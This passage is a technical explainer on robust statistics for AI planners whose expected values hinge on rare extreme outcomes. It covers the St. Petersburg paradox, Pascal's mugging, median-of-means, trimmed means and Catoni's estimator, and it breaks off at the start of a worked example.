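# Robust Statistics for AI Planners Whose Expected Values Depend on Rare, Extreme Outcomes

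## How rare outcomes come to dominate an expected value

The expected value, or mean, of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 10. Decision theorists usually average utility, a number for how good an outcome is according to whoever is choosing, and their standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out two arguments for this advice. The first is that over enough trials the average payoff very probably lands close to the expected value, so a habit of maximizing expected value very probably beats the alternatives. The second is that anyone who obeys John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms of rational preference chooses as if maximizing the expectation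 of some utility function.

An AI planner scores possible actions or policies by their predicted outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an ideal planner, with a world-model that gives every possible course of events a probability, a utility function that gives each one a number, and enough computing power to find the policy with the highest expected utility. No real machine has that much computing power, because the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially with the number of steps. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) tests a general-purpose learning agent on several games, including a version of Pacman that has 10⁶⁰ distinct states and shows the agent only part of what is going on. Planning in this game would be hard even for an agent that knew the true rules.

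So real planners sample rollouts. A rollout is one simulated or real trial of an action, and it gives one payoff. *Simulation Based Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes and Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2020) describes a very simple scheme: simulate a fixed number of trajectories for each action, average the rewards, and take the action with the highest average. Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, samples futures more selectively. But Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Expected Values* that classical versions of the search still store a single number per action, usually the mean of the rollouts. A few very unlikely outcomes can account for nearly all of that mean.

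### The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

The oldest example goes back to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the modern form, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. A game of n flips has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds one dollar to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected value is infinite. Yet half of all games pay two dollars, and three quarters pay four dollars or less.

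Capping the game makes its expected value finite, but much of that value still comes from rare outcomes. Suppose the casino ends the game after 40 flips and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up. The expected value is then 40 dollars, and half of it comes from the fewer than one in a million games that last more than 20 flips.

Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered that an extra coin matters less to a rich player than to a poor one. If the value of money grows only as its square root, Cramer's version of the game is worth about 2.9 coins. This resolves the original game, but the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the declining value of each extra coin. Philosophers now discuss a version that pays 2ⁿ units of utility instead of money.

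In Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The threat is absurdly unlikely, but not unlikely enough to offset the number of deaths threatened. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a probability that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that describes it, and a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that reasoned like this. Unless the far-fetched scenarios happened to cancel out exactly, tiny differences between their probabilities would determine what the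 AI did, and the fate of the Earth would have almost no effect on its decisions.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with simple numbers. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, or one unit of utility. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 units, minus the one he gives up with the wallet. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

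Some people reply that Pascal's probability is wrong. Kosonen reports a proposal from the philosopher Peter Baumann that the more a stranger promises, the less one should believe him, with belief falling faster than the promise grows. If that is right, the mugger can't persuade Pascal by promising more. This changes the probabilities but still bases the decision on the mean. So does putting a ceiling on utility, and Kosonen notes that the mugging still works if the ceiling is very high.

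### Heavy tails and moment bounds

Statisticians often meet milder cases. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate the behavior of averages. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, can be infinite for such a distribution even when the mean is finite. For example, if the St. Petersburg prize is changed from 2ⁿ to 1.5ⁿ, the expected value drops to 3, but the variance is still infinite because each further flip multiplies the squared prize by 2.25 and only halves the probability. The average is finite if the distance is raised to a power below about 1.7 instead of squared.

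That is why theorems in this area assume a moment bound, which is an upper limit on the variance or, where the variance might be infinite, on the average of |X − mean| raised to some power between 1 and 2. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) writes this power as 1 + ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 1. A smaller ε allows distributions with heavier tails.

### A planner with two actions

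Suppose a planner has to choose between two actions. Action A yields 1 for certain. Action B yields 10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1,000, a thousand times that of A.

The planner doesn't know B's odds, so it estimates B's value from 10,000 rollouts. The chance that the jackpot never turns up is (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power 10,000, or about 99%. In that case the sample mean is 0 and the planner picks A. In the other 1% of cases, the jackpot nearly always turns up exactly once. The sample mean is then 10⁹/10,000 = 100,000, a hundred times the true value, and the planner picks B. The sample mean is always a multiple of 100,000, so no single planner gets an estimate near 1,000, even though the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many such planners is 1,000.

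B has only two outcomes, so its variance is finite but large, at about 10¹². Its standard deviation is therefore about a million. Averaging n independent rollouts divides the standard deviation by √n, so after 10,000 rollouts the typical error is about 10,000, ten times the mean the planner is trying to estimate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the mean would take about 100 million rollouts.

Overestimates are harder to avoid when the planner has more options, because choosing the highest score favors the action with the luckiest sample. If the planner has a hundred separate actions just like B and runs 10,000 rollouts of each, the chance that at least one action shows a jackpot is about 63%. The planner then picks that action, at a score of 100,000.

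Action C is B with the sign flipped. It yields −10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, so its expected value is −1,000. Ten thousand trials of C, like those of B, all give zero 99% of the time. When both do, the planner's data on B and C are identical, and no formula that uses only the data can tell them apart. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses a pair of distributions with this shape to prove a limit on how accurate any estimator of the mean can be.

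### Estimation and evaluation

So far we have discussed the estimation problem, in which the planner needs to know the mean but can't determine it precisely from its samples.

Suppose instead that the planner knows B's odds, so it can calculate that B's expected value is 1,000. One might still hesitate to give up a sure 1 for a gamble that pays nothing 999,999 times in a million. In this evaluation problem, the planner already has a probability distribution, from its world-model or its credences (degrees of belief), and the question is whether the mean of that distribution should guide the choice. Both classic puzzles are evaluation problems. The St. Petersburg player knows the rules of the game exactly, and Bostrom's Pascal collects no data but states a credence and multiplies it by the payoff.

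Trinh and colleagues give an example with small numbers. One action returns 5 for certain, and another returns 10 or 0 with equal chances. Both have a mean of 5, so knowing the means more precisely can't distinguish them. A planner designed to guard against bad results needs a different score. Trinh and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst x% of outcomes for a chosen x. If x is small enough, the score is 5 for the first action and 0 for the second.

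We can tell the two problems apart by imagining unlimited rollouts, which would solve the estimation problem but leave the evaluation problem unchanged.

A planner can face both problems in the same decision. Suppose it has a simulator of its world in which B pays off one time in a million. In a sense the planner already has the whole distribution, since the simulator's code determines it. But if the simulator is complicated, the planner can't work out the odds from the code. It has to infer them from 10,000 runs, which is the estimation problem. With a far faster computer, it could run the simulator ten billion times and estimate B's expected value to within a percent or two of 1,000. That would solve the estimation problem, but the planner would then take B and almost certainly get nothing.

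The two problems have opposite effects on the planner's choice here. Poor sampling makes the planner skip B 99% of the time, and a critic who thinks B is a foolish gamble would approve. Better sampling makes it choose B almost every time, so by this critic's standard, improving the estimates makes the planner worse.

(The simulator might also be wrong about the one in a million. Levine's example of a false world-model is a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the address. Extra rollouts inside a wrong model only measure the wrong number more exactly.)

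Robust statistics developed around the estimation problem. Lugosi and Mendelson trace the field to statisticians' early concern about the quality of the sample mean when the distribution is heavy-tailed or the data contain outliers. The estimators they survey, such as the median-of-means and the trimmed mean, limit the influence of extreme data points but still estimate the mean. Bubeck and colleagues also target the mean, in their study of an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown, heavy-tailed rewards. They replace the sample mean with robust estimators and grade the agent by its regret, which is how far its expected earnings fall short of what the action with the highest true mean would have earned. An agent that avoided B because of its long odds would lose 999 per round on that measure.

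Others have applied the idea to evaluation. Abram Demski's blog post *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* (2013) draws on the use of medians in robust statistics and explores ranking actions by their median utility, the highest utility that an action has at least a 50% chance of equaling or exceeding. Demski calls this "robust utility theory" and motivates it partly by Pascal's mugging. B's median is 0 and A's is 1, so A ranks higher however large B's jackpot is. Stuart Armstrong's post *Median utility rather than mean?* applies the same rule to whole policies. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* reaches a similar result by having agents treat very small probabilities as zero, regardless of the stakes.

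These proposals may be good, but the statistical reasons for robustness don't automatically support them. Robust estimators give extreme data less weight because, in a small sample, such data can mislead about the mean. An agent that knows B's odds has no sampling error to correct. Given enough rollouts, a sound estimator of the mean puts B near 1,000, while B's median remains 0. Any argument for ignoring the jackpot must therefore come from outside estimation theory. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objected that the median is robust because it is indifferent to outliers, which may not be what anyone wants from a measure of utility. Another described a policy whose possible outcomes are one pony, two ponies, and the conversion of the universe into paperclips, and whose median outcome is one pony.

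## How robust estimators of the mean work

When a planner estimates an action's value from n rollouts, two numbers describe the estimate's accuracy. The margin is an error size, and the confidence parameter, δ, is the probability that the estimate misses the true value by more than the margin. For a fixed number of rollouts, a smaller δ means a wider margin. Estimators differ mainly in how quickly the margin widens as δ shrinks.

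### Why the sample mean does badly

The most common measure of an estimator's accuracy is its average squared error. For the sample mean of n payoffs, this is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single payoff. Catoni (2010) points out in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* that no estimator has a smaller worst-case average squared error, provided normal distributions are among the possibilities. But an estimator with a small average squared error can still have a tiny chance of an enormous error.

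If the payoffs are normally distributed, the sample mean has a margin of at most σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), with natural logarithms here and below. Because of the logarithm, the margin grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million widens it by only about two thirds.

If the planner knows only that the variance is finite, it has to rely on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every such distribution. The inequality puts the chance that the mean of n samples misses the true mean by more than t at no more than σ²/(nt²), where σ² is the variance. Setting this bound equal to the allowed failure probability δ and solving for t gives a margin of σ/√(nδ). Cutting δ by a factor of 10,000 therefore widens the margin a hundredfold.

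Catoni proved that Chebyshev's inequality is almost exact for some distributions. Consider a payoff that is 0 except with probability 10⁻¹⁰, when it is either 100,000σ or −100,000σ with equal chance. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is σ. In 10,000 rollouts, the chance of seeing an extreme payoff is about one in a million. One such payoff moves the sample mean by 100,000σ/10,000 = 10σ, which is Chebyshev's margin for n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

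The central limit theorem guarantees that the errors of the sample mean eventually look normal for any fixed distribution with finite variance. It doesn't help here because it puts no bound on how many rollouts that takes. The sample mean's weaknesses disappear as the sample grows without limit, which Catoni suggests is one reason nobody had noticed that it could be improved on so generally.

A sub-Gaussian estimator has a margin of at most Lσ√(log(2/δ)/n), for some constant L, on every distribution with finite variance, so it does about as well on heavy-tailed data as the sample mean does on normal data. Lugosi and Mendelson use their pair of two-outcome distributions, shaped like actions B and C, to show that no estimator can guarantee a margin below σ√(log(1/δ)/n), which leaves only the constant to improve.

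This matters because a planner that scores many actions needs a δ far below 0.05. It will pick the action with the highest score, so all its scores need to be roughly right. For a 99.9% chance that 1,000 scores are all within their margins, the simplest safe choice is δ = 10⁻⁶ for each. Catoni gives a more extreme example from statistics, in which someone selects 10 parameters out of 100 by testing every combination. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ combinations, so 95% confidence in the whole comparison requires a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each. With 10,000 data points, Chebyshev's margin is then about 186,000σ, while the margin for normal data is only 0.08σ.

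### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator goes back at least to Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983. The planner splits its n rollouts into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. The result is the sample mean when k = 1 and the sample median when k = n. The sample median can be far from the mean if the distribution is lopsided.

Lugosi and Mendelson set the number of blocks, k, to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up. For δ = 10⁻⁶, k is 111, so 10,000 rollouts give about 90 per block. In the example above, an extreme payoff distorts the average of one block. The other 110 blocks average 0, so the median is 0, which is correct.

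The general proof is short. Call the block size m, so that m = n/k. A block average has standard deviation σ/√m, and by Chebyshev's inequality it lands more than 2σ/√m from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the block averages are. Since the blocks are independent, the number of bad ones is at worst like the number of heads in k flips of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. One expects k/4 heads, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such counts, puts the chance of k/2 or more at no more than e^(−k/8). With k = 8 log(1/δ), this is δ. Substituting the same k into 2σ/√m gives the margin:

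σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n)

The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality only at a failure chance of one in four, where the bound isn't very loose. Taking the median of the block means then makes the failure chance fall exponentially with the number of blocks.

The planner needs δ to set the number of blocks, but it doesn't need σ. Each block needs at least one rollout, so with fewer than 111 rollouts per action, this method can't guarantee a failure probability of one in a million.

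Median-of-means is also less accurate than the sample mean when the data are mild. Lugosi and Mendelson report a result by Minsker and Strawn for distributions with a finite third moment (the average of |X − mean|³ is finite). If the number of blocks k grows more slowly than √n, the errors of median-of-means approach a normal distribution with variance π/2 times that of the sample mean's errors, so typical errors are about 25% larger. With a finite third moment, any k up to a constant multiple of √n gives a sub-Gaussian margin, and one choice of k works for a wide range of δ.

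### Trimmed and Winsorized means

A more obvious remedy is to remove or change the extreme values before averaging. The trimmed mean deletes a fixed number of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. The Winsorized mean keeps every value but replaces those beyond a cutoff with the cutoff value. Tukey and others studied both in the 1960s, but Oliveira and Orenstein only recently proved a sub-Gaussian guarantee for the trimmed mean at finite sample sizes, according to Lugosi and Mendelson.

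Deciding how much to cut is hard because cutting too little leaves in values that can badly distort the average, and cutting too much removes part of what the planner wants to measure. The estimator should cut on the order of log(1/δ) rollouts from each end, which is a fraction of order log(1/δ)/n. That number doesn't depend on n, so the fraction shrinks as the sample grows.

Lugosi and Mendelson analyze a version that is easy to reason about. It uses half of the sample to set the cutoffs, then averages the other half after replacing any value beyond a cutoff with that cutoff. If each half has n rollouts, the share of the first half beyond each cutoff is 16 log(8/δ)/(3n). With 10,000 rollouts in total and δ = 10⁻⁶, that share is about 1.7%, or 85 of 5,000 rollouts.

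Their proof has three steps. First, the cutoffs from the first half of the data are very probably close to the true cutoffs for that share of the distribution. Second, moving the values outside the cutoffs to the nearest cutoff changes the mean by at most an amount of order σ times the square root of the share, because finite variance limits how much so small a share can contribute to the mean. Third, the adjusted values from the second half are independent and bounded, so their average has a margin of error much like that of normal data. The errors from the second and third steps are both of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), and they add up to at most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n).

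Splitting the sample makes the proof simple but wastes data. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2025), in *Winsorized mean estimation with heavy tails and adversarial contamination*, remove the split and set the cutoffs on the same data that they average. They also remark that an estimator of this kind, which Lugosi and Mendelson call a trimmed mean, would more commonly be called a Winsorized mean. The gain is largest in small samples. With 100 data points and δ = 0.01, the split-sample formula gives a share of about 71% to move in at each end, which would put the lower cutoff above the upper one. The new version can be computed, though it still moves in a lot of the data, about 20 points at each end.

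*Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee for the trimmed mean itself that also doesn't require splitting the sample. The number of points to trim is log(4/δ), rounded up. For δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 16 points, whether the planner has ten thousand rollouts or ten million.

### Catoni's estimator

Blocks and cutoffs are fairly blunt instruments. Catoni instead starts from the fact that the sample mean is a balance point. It is the number y for which the deviations X₁ − y, X₂ − y and so on sum to zero. Each payoff affects y in proportion to its distance, so one payoff that is far enough away can outweigh all the others. Catoni replaces each deviation with a function ψ that grows much more slowly, and takes as the estimate the y that solves

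ψ((X₁ − y)/s) + ψ((X₂ − y)/s) + … + ψ((Xₙ − y)/s) = 0

Here s is a scale that the planner has to choose, and ψ(x) is log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). Statisticians call ψ an influence function. For small x it is almost equal to x, so ordinary payoffs count about as much as they do in the sample mean. But ψ(10) is only about 4, and ψ(1,000) is about 13.

The formula for ψ was chosen to make the proof work. To get a margin that depends on log(1/δ), one usually bounds the average of an exponential of the errors, but that average can be infinite for heavy-tailed data. The exponential of ψ(x), however, is at most 1 + x + x²/2, and the average of this expression depends only on the mean and variance of the data. The standard argument therefore works as long as the variance is finite. It shows that the sum above is very probably negative when y is slightly too high and positive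 when y is slightly too low, so the solution very probably lies between those two values.

The best scale is roughly σ√(n/(2 log(1/δ))), and the margin is then

σ√(2 log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ)))

The estimate exceeds the true mean by more than this bound with probability δ and falls below it by more than the bound with the same probability, so the overall failure probability is 2δ. The bound holds whenever n is greater than 2 log(1/δ). For large n, no estimator can achieve a constant smaller than √2, even when the data are normal.

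With n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the scale is about 19σ, so payoffs within a few standard deviations of the mean keep nearly all of their influence. In the earlier example, the extreme payoff of 100,000σ counts as about 313σ and shifts the estimate by 0.03σ instead of 10σ.

Catoni warns against confusing this approach with older robust statistics, which assumes that the data roughly follow a known family of distributions and may replace the mean with another measure of the center. Catoni estimates the mean itself and truncates extreme values far less. The estimator can also help with less extreme distributions. In simulations with mixtures of two or three normal distributions and samples of 100 to 2,000, it could narrow confidence intervals by more than 25%.

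The drawback is that the best scale depends on σ, which a planner rarely knows. An upper bound on the variance is enough, though the margin grows with the bound. If no bound is available, Catoni uses a method due to Lepski. It runs the estimator with a series of guesses at the variance, each of which gives an interval for the mean. The estimate is the middle of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones, and it is nearly as accurate as if the variance were known. But the planner still can't state its margin in units of payoff, because that requires a bound on σ. This is true of every estimator in this section, including those that run without σ.

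### Lee and Valiant's estimator

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, showed how to achieve the best constant in the error bound without knowing the variance, which for some years had seemed impossible. Their estimator has three steps.

1. Compute a median-of-means estimate with log(1/δ) blocks, as a first guess at the mean.
2. Give each data point a discard fraction proportional to its squared distance from the first guess, capped at 1. Choose the constant of proportionality so that the fractions add up to exactly ⅓ log(1/δ).
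3. Replace the discarded fraction of each point with the first guess, and average.

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the estimator discards fractions of rollouts that add up to about 4.6 out of 10,000, mostly from the farthest points.

The odd-looking third comes from counting rare events. Suppose a payoff is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise, like action B with a smaller jackpot. The number of ones in a sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, whose mean we can call λ. This distribution leans to the right. Lee and Valiant calculate that the counts with probability at least δ run from about √(2λ log(1/δ)) below λ + ⅓ log(1/δ) to the same distance above it. If λ is 1,000 and δ is 10⁻⁶, that is from about 838 to 1,171, and the middle of the range is 4.6 too high. Subtracting ⅓ log(1/δ) from the count recenters it. (The approximation needs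 λ to be well above log(1/δ). For action B and 10,000 rollouts, λ is 0.01.)

The margin is σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) times a factor that tends to 1 as δ and log(1/δ)/n both tend to 0. The theorem does not specify how close to 1 the factor is for a given sample, whereas Catoni's formula is exact enough to use at any sample size above its minimum.

*Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (Catão, Resende and Orenstein, 2025) treats trimmed means, Winsorized means and Lee and Valiant's estimator as members of one family. Each starts from a first guess at the mean and reduces the weight of points far from it. If the first guess comes from separate data and has a margin of R, the improved estimate has a margin of order (σ + R)√(log(1/δ)/n), so even a first guess that is off by a few σ leads to a sub-Gaussian estimate. The sample median can serve as the first guess, even though it may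 not approach the mean as the sample grows, because the correction restores most of the difference between the two. A planner that ranked actions by their medians would omit this correction.

### Ten thousand rollouts, one chance in a million

To compare the guarantees, suppose the planner runs 10,000 rollouts of an action and accepts a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

| Estimator | What the planner must supply | Guaranteed margin |
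|---|---|---|
| Sample mean (Chebyshev) | nothing | 10σ |
| Trimmed mean, 16 points off each end | δ | 0.65σ |
| Winsorized mean, split sample | δ | 0.51σ |
| Median-of-means, 111 blocks | δ | 0.21σ |
| Catoni | δ and σ | 0.053σ |
| Lee and Valiant | δ | about 0.053σ, leaving out the factor that tends to 1 |

Catoni's figure assumes a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the margin in each direction. If the total chance for both directions is one in a million, the margin becomes 0.054σ. The sample mean of 10,000 normally distributed payoffs has a margin of 0.049σ, so Catoni's margin is about a tenth wider, but it holds for any distribution with that variance.

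The table shows proven margins, and some proofs are looser than others, so the order of the rows does not rank how well the estimators perform. Kock and Preinerstorfer say that the constants in their own bound are probably far too cautious, and the trimmed mean's position near the top of the table probably reflects its proof more than its typical errors. The gap between the sample mean and the other estimators is not just a result of loose proofs, because the sample mean does perform that badly on some distributions.

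*Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* states its results as the number of rollouts needed to reach a fixed margin of error. To get within 0.1σ of the true mean with the same confidence, the planner needs 100 million rollouts if it relies on the sample mean and Chebyshev's inequality. It needs about 430,000 with the trimmed mean, 44,000 with median-of-means and fewer than 3,000 with Catoni's estimator.

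These improvements are large, but every margin is a multiple of σ. For action B, σ is about a million, so even Catoni's margin is about 53,000 after 10,000 rollouts. Reducing it to 100, a tenth of B's mean, would take nearly three billion rollouts. The sample mean would need 100 trillion for the same guarantee.

Very little room for improvement remains at this sample size. In *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, van Parys and Zwart (2026) search over all non-decreasing influence functions for the one that makes errors above a chosen size Δ as rare as possible. There are infinitely many such functions, but they show that the search reduces to choosing two numbers. These define an upper and a lower curve, and any non-decreasing function between the curves is optimal. The curves have the same logarithmic form as the ones Catoni had proposed without deriving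 them.

When the variance σ² is known, their estimator overshoots the mean by more than Δ with probability at most (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2), and the same bound holds for undershooting. No estimator can make this probability fall at a faster exponential rate as n grows. The proof of that limit depends on how similar two distributions can look when their means are 2Δ apart, which is the same difficulty the planner has with B and C.

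With 10,000 rollouts and a one-in-a-million chance of error on each side, the new margin agrees with Catoni's to within a tenth of a percent. With 50 rollouts, Catoni's margin is 1.11σ and the new one is 0.86σ. With 27 or fewer, Catoni's formula gives no margin, while the new one still does. This could matter to a planner that can run only a few dozen rollouts per action, provided the variance is known. Van Parys and Zwart describe a choice between exact constants on a known class of distributions and the right order of accuracy on an unknown one.

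### Corrupted rollouts

So far, every rollout has been a genuine draw from the action's distribution. Much of the recent work instead allows an adversary to inspect the whole sample and change a fixed fraction of it. Guarantees that hold against such an adversary also cover accidental faults, such as a simulator that sometimes returns meaningless values.

Median-of-means copes with this because a changed rollout can spoil only the block it is in. If the adversary changes 100 rollouts out of 10,000, at most 100 blocks go bad, so with more than 200 blocks most are still clean. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that with a suitable number of blocks the margin is of order σ(√(log(2/δ)/n) + √a), where a is the corrupted fraction. The √a term doesn't shrink as the planner runs more rollouts. With 1% corruption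 it is 0.1σ, before constants. No estimator can improve on the order of this bound if all one knows is that the variance is finite.

Median-of-means is less accurate than the trimmed mean on corrupted data when the tails are light. For sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, corrupting a fraction a of the data causes an unavoidable error of order a√log(1/a). The trimmed mean achieves this rate, but the error of median-of-means is of order a^(2/3). At 1% corruption, that is about 0.02σ for the trimmed mean and 0.05σ for median-of-means, ignoring constants. But de Juan and Mazuelas find that median-of-means has an error of only order a on a class of symmetric distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

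How much corruption an estimator is known to tolerate depends partly on the proof. de Juan and Mazuelas allow up to 40% for median-of-means and cite earlier results that allow 36% for Catoni's estimator and 13% for the trimmed mean. The Winsorized mean of Kock and Preinerstorfer works for any fraction below one half, beyond which no estimator works. Lee and Valiant's estimator originally had no such guarantee, but Lee, Mckelvie and colleagues (2025) proved one in *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, with an error from corruption of the optimal order σ√a. They also showed that the estimator is as efficient as the sample mean in large samples.

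### When the variance is infinite

A margin in units of σ is useless when the variance is infinite, as it is in the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 1.5ⁿ. The planner may still have a bound M on the pth moment, for some p between 1 and 2. The natural unit of error is then M^(1/p), which equals σ when p = 2 and M is the variance.

Median-of-means still works, with almost the same proof. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) gives a compact version, which uses an inequality due to von Bahr and Esseen instead of the variance to limit how far a block average is likely to stray. For blocks of m rollouts, the average differs from the true mean by more than (8M)^(1/p)/m^((p−1)/p) with probability at most 1/4. The argument about the median is unchanged. The planner needs only the number of blocks to run the estimator, not p or M.

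The resulting margin is of order M^(1/p)(log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p), and Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound for every estimator. Halving the margin therefore takes 2^(p/(p−1)) times as many rollouts, which is 4 times as many at p = 2, 8 times at p = 1.5, and 2,048 times at p = 1.1.

For the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 1.5ⁿ, one can take p = 1.5. With 10,000 plays, 111 blocks and δ = 10⁻⁶, the 2026 proof gives a margin of a little under 4 dollars, which is larger than the mean of 3 dollars.

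Catoni's method also extends to this setting. Several groups replaced the x²/2 inside the logarithm with a multiple of |x|^p, and van Parys and Zwart have proved that the best constant from that work can't be improved for small δ. The planner has to know p and M to use these influence functions. Lee and Valiant's estimator requires neither, and Lee and colleagues show that it also achieves the optimal order when the variance is infinite.

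A planner that runs its rollouts one at a time may prefer an estimator that it can update as it goes. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues, 2024) describes one that computes a pilot estimate from a few early samples, moves any later value beyond a fixed distance from that estimate back to that distance, and then averages. Earlier estimators of this type measured distance from zero, so their accuracy depended on where zero was relative to the data. The new estimator's margin has the same order as that of median-of-means, with small explicit constants, but the planner must know p and M.

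This result suits sequential sampling for two reasons. The rollouts don't have to be independent, as long as each has the same mean and moment bound given everything that came before it. The basic guarantee also holds for all sample sizes at once, so the planner can check its estimate after every rollout and stop at any time. This guarantee is tightest at a sample size chosen beforehand. A variant stays tight at every size, but its bound includes an extra factor that grows extremely slowly, like the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

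The mean can be finite even when no moment of a power above 1 is. van Parys and Zwart also consider such heavy-tailed distributions, for which one can bound only the average of |X − mean| times a slowly growing function, such as a logarithm. Their estimators are still close to the best possible, but the best possible margin shrinks only like a power of log n, or more slowly.

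## What the estimators leave out

An estimate of an action's value can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error varies from one sample to the next, so it would average out over many planners with separate samples. Bias is the gap that would remain between the average of their estimates and the true mean. The sample mean has no bias because it counts every payoff in full. Robust estimators reduce random error by giving extreme payoffs less weight, but this introduces bias whenever the extremes on one side matter more than those on the other.

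### The bias from cutting off a tail

The bias is easiest to work out for a Winsorized mean, which replaces every payoff above a cutoff u with u. This lowers each payoff X above the cutoff by X − u and leaves the others unchanged, so the mean falls by the average of max(X − u, 0), the expected excess over the cutoff. A second cutoff at the low end raises the mean by the expected shortfall below it. The two effects cancel if the distribution is symmetric and the cutoffs are equally far from its center. But the score is too low for an action with rare, large gains and too high for one with rare, large losses.

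How much the planner loses depends on how quickly the tail thins out. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which a payoff exceeds x with probability x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. A smaller tail index, a, means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if a is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if a is 1 or less.

Winsorizing the top share e of this distribution puts the cutoff at u = e^(−1/a). The expected excess is the area under x^(−a) beyond u, which is u^(1−a)/(a − 1), or e^(1−1/a)/(a − 1). Dividing by the mean, a/(a − 1), gives the fraction of the mean that disappears:

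e^(1−1/a)/a

With the top 0.1% cut, the loss is as follows.

| Tail index a | Fraction of the mean lost |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 1.1 | 49% |

Deleting the top 0.1% of values lowers the mean by about 0.9% at a = 3 and 53% at a = 1.1, which is more than replacing them with the cutoff value does.

More rollouts reduce the bias, because the estimator has to cut a smaller share of a larger sample. But when the tail is heavy, the bias shrinks much more slowly than the share. Halving the bias takes about 2.8 times as many rollouts at a = 3 and 2,048 times as many at a = 1.1.

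In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) describe choosing how many points to cut as a trade-off between bias and variance. Cutting none gives the sample mean, and cutting nearly all of them gives the sample median. They cut as few as their guarantee allows, but even that is too many for action B (10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise 0). Once the planner cuts more than the top millionth of B's distribution, the cutoff is 0 and the expected excess beyond it is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000, which is B's entire mean.

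*Optimality in Mean Estimation* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2023) turns this split into a general measure of how hard a distribution's mean is to estimate. The measure is the sum of two terms, both calculated after removing the probability mass farthest from the mean, a share of 0.45 log(1/δ)/n. The first term is the distance between the original mean and the mean of what is left. The second is the standard deviation of what is left, times √(4.5 log(1/δ)/n). For every distribution with a finite mean, the error of median-of-means is at most a constant multiple of this sum.

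For B with 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.01, the share to remove is about two in 10,000. The jackpot's probability is one in a million, so removing that share leaves only outcomes of 0. The second term is then 0 and the first is 1,000, so B's difficulty comes entirely from bias.

Dang and colleagues prove that each distribution has a similar one with a clearly different mean, and that n rollouts aren't enough to distinguish the two reliably. No estimator can do much better than their measure on both. The result has to cover a pair of distributions because an estimator that always returned 1,000 would be perfect for B alone. For B, their construction keeps three quarters of the jackpot's probability, which gives a second distribution with a mean of 750. Its tails are no heavier than B's, so assuming that higher moments exist doesn't rule it out.

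### Action B, estimator by estimator

Suppose the planner runs 10,000 rollouts of B and accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.01. As before, σ is about a million, and 99% of samples contain no jackpot. Nearly all the others contain exactly one.

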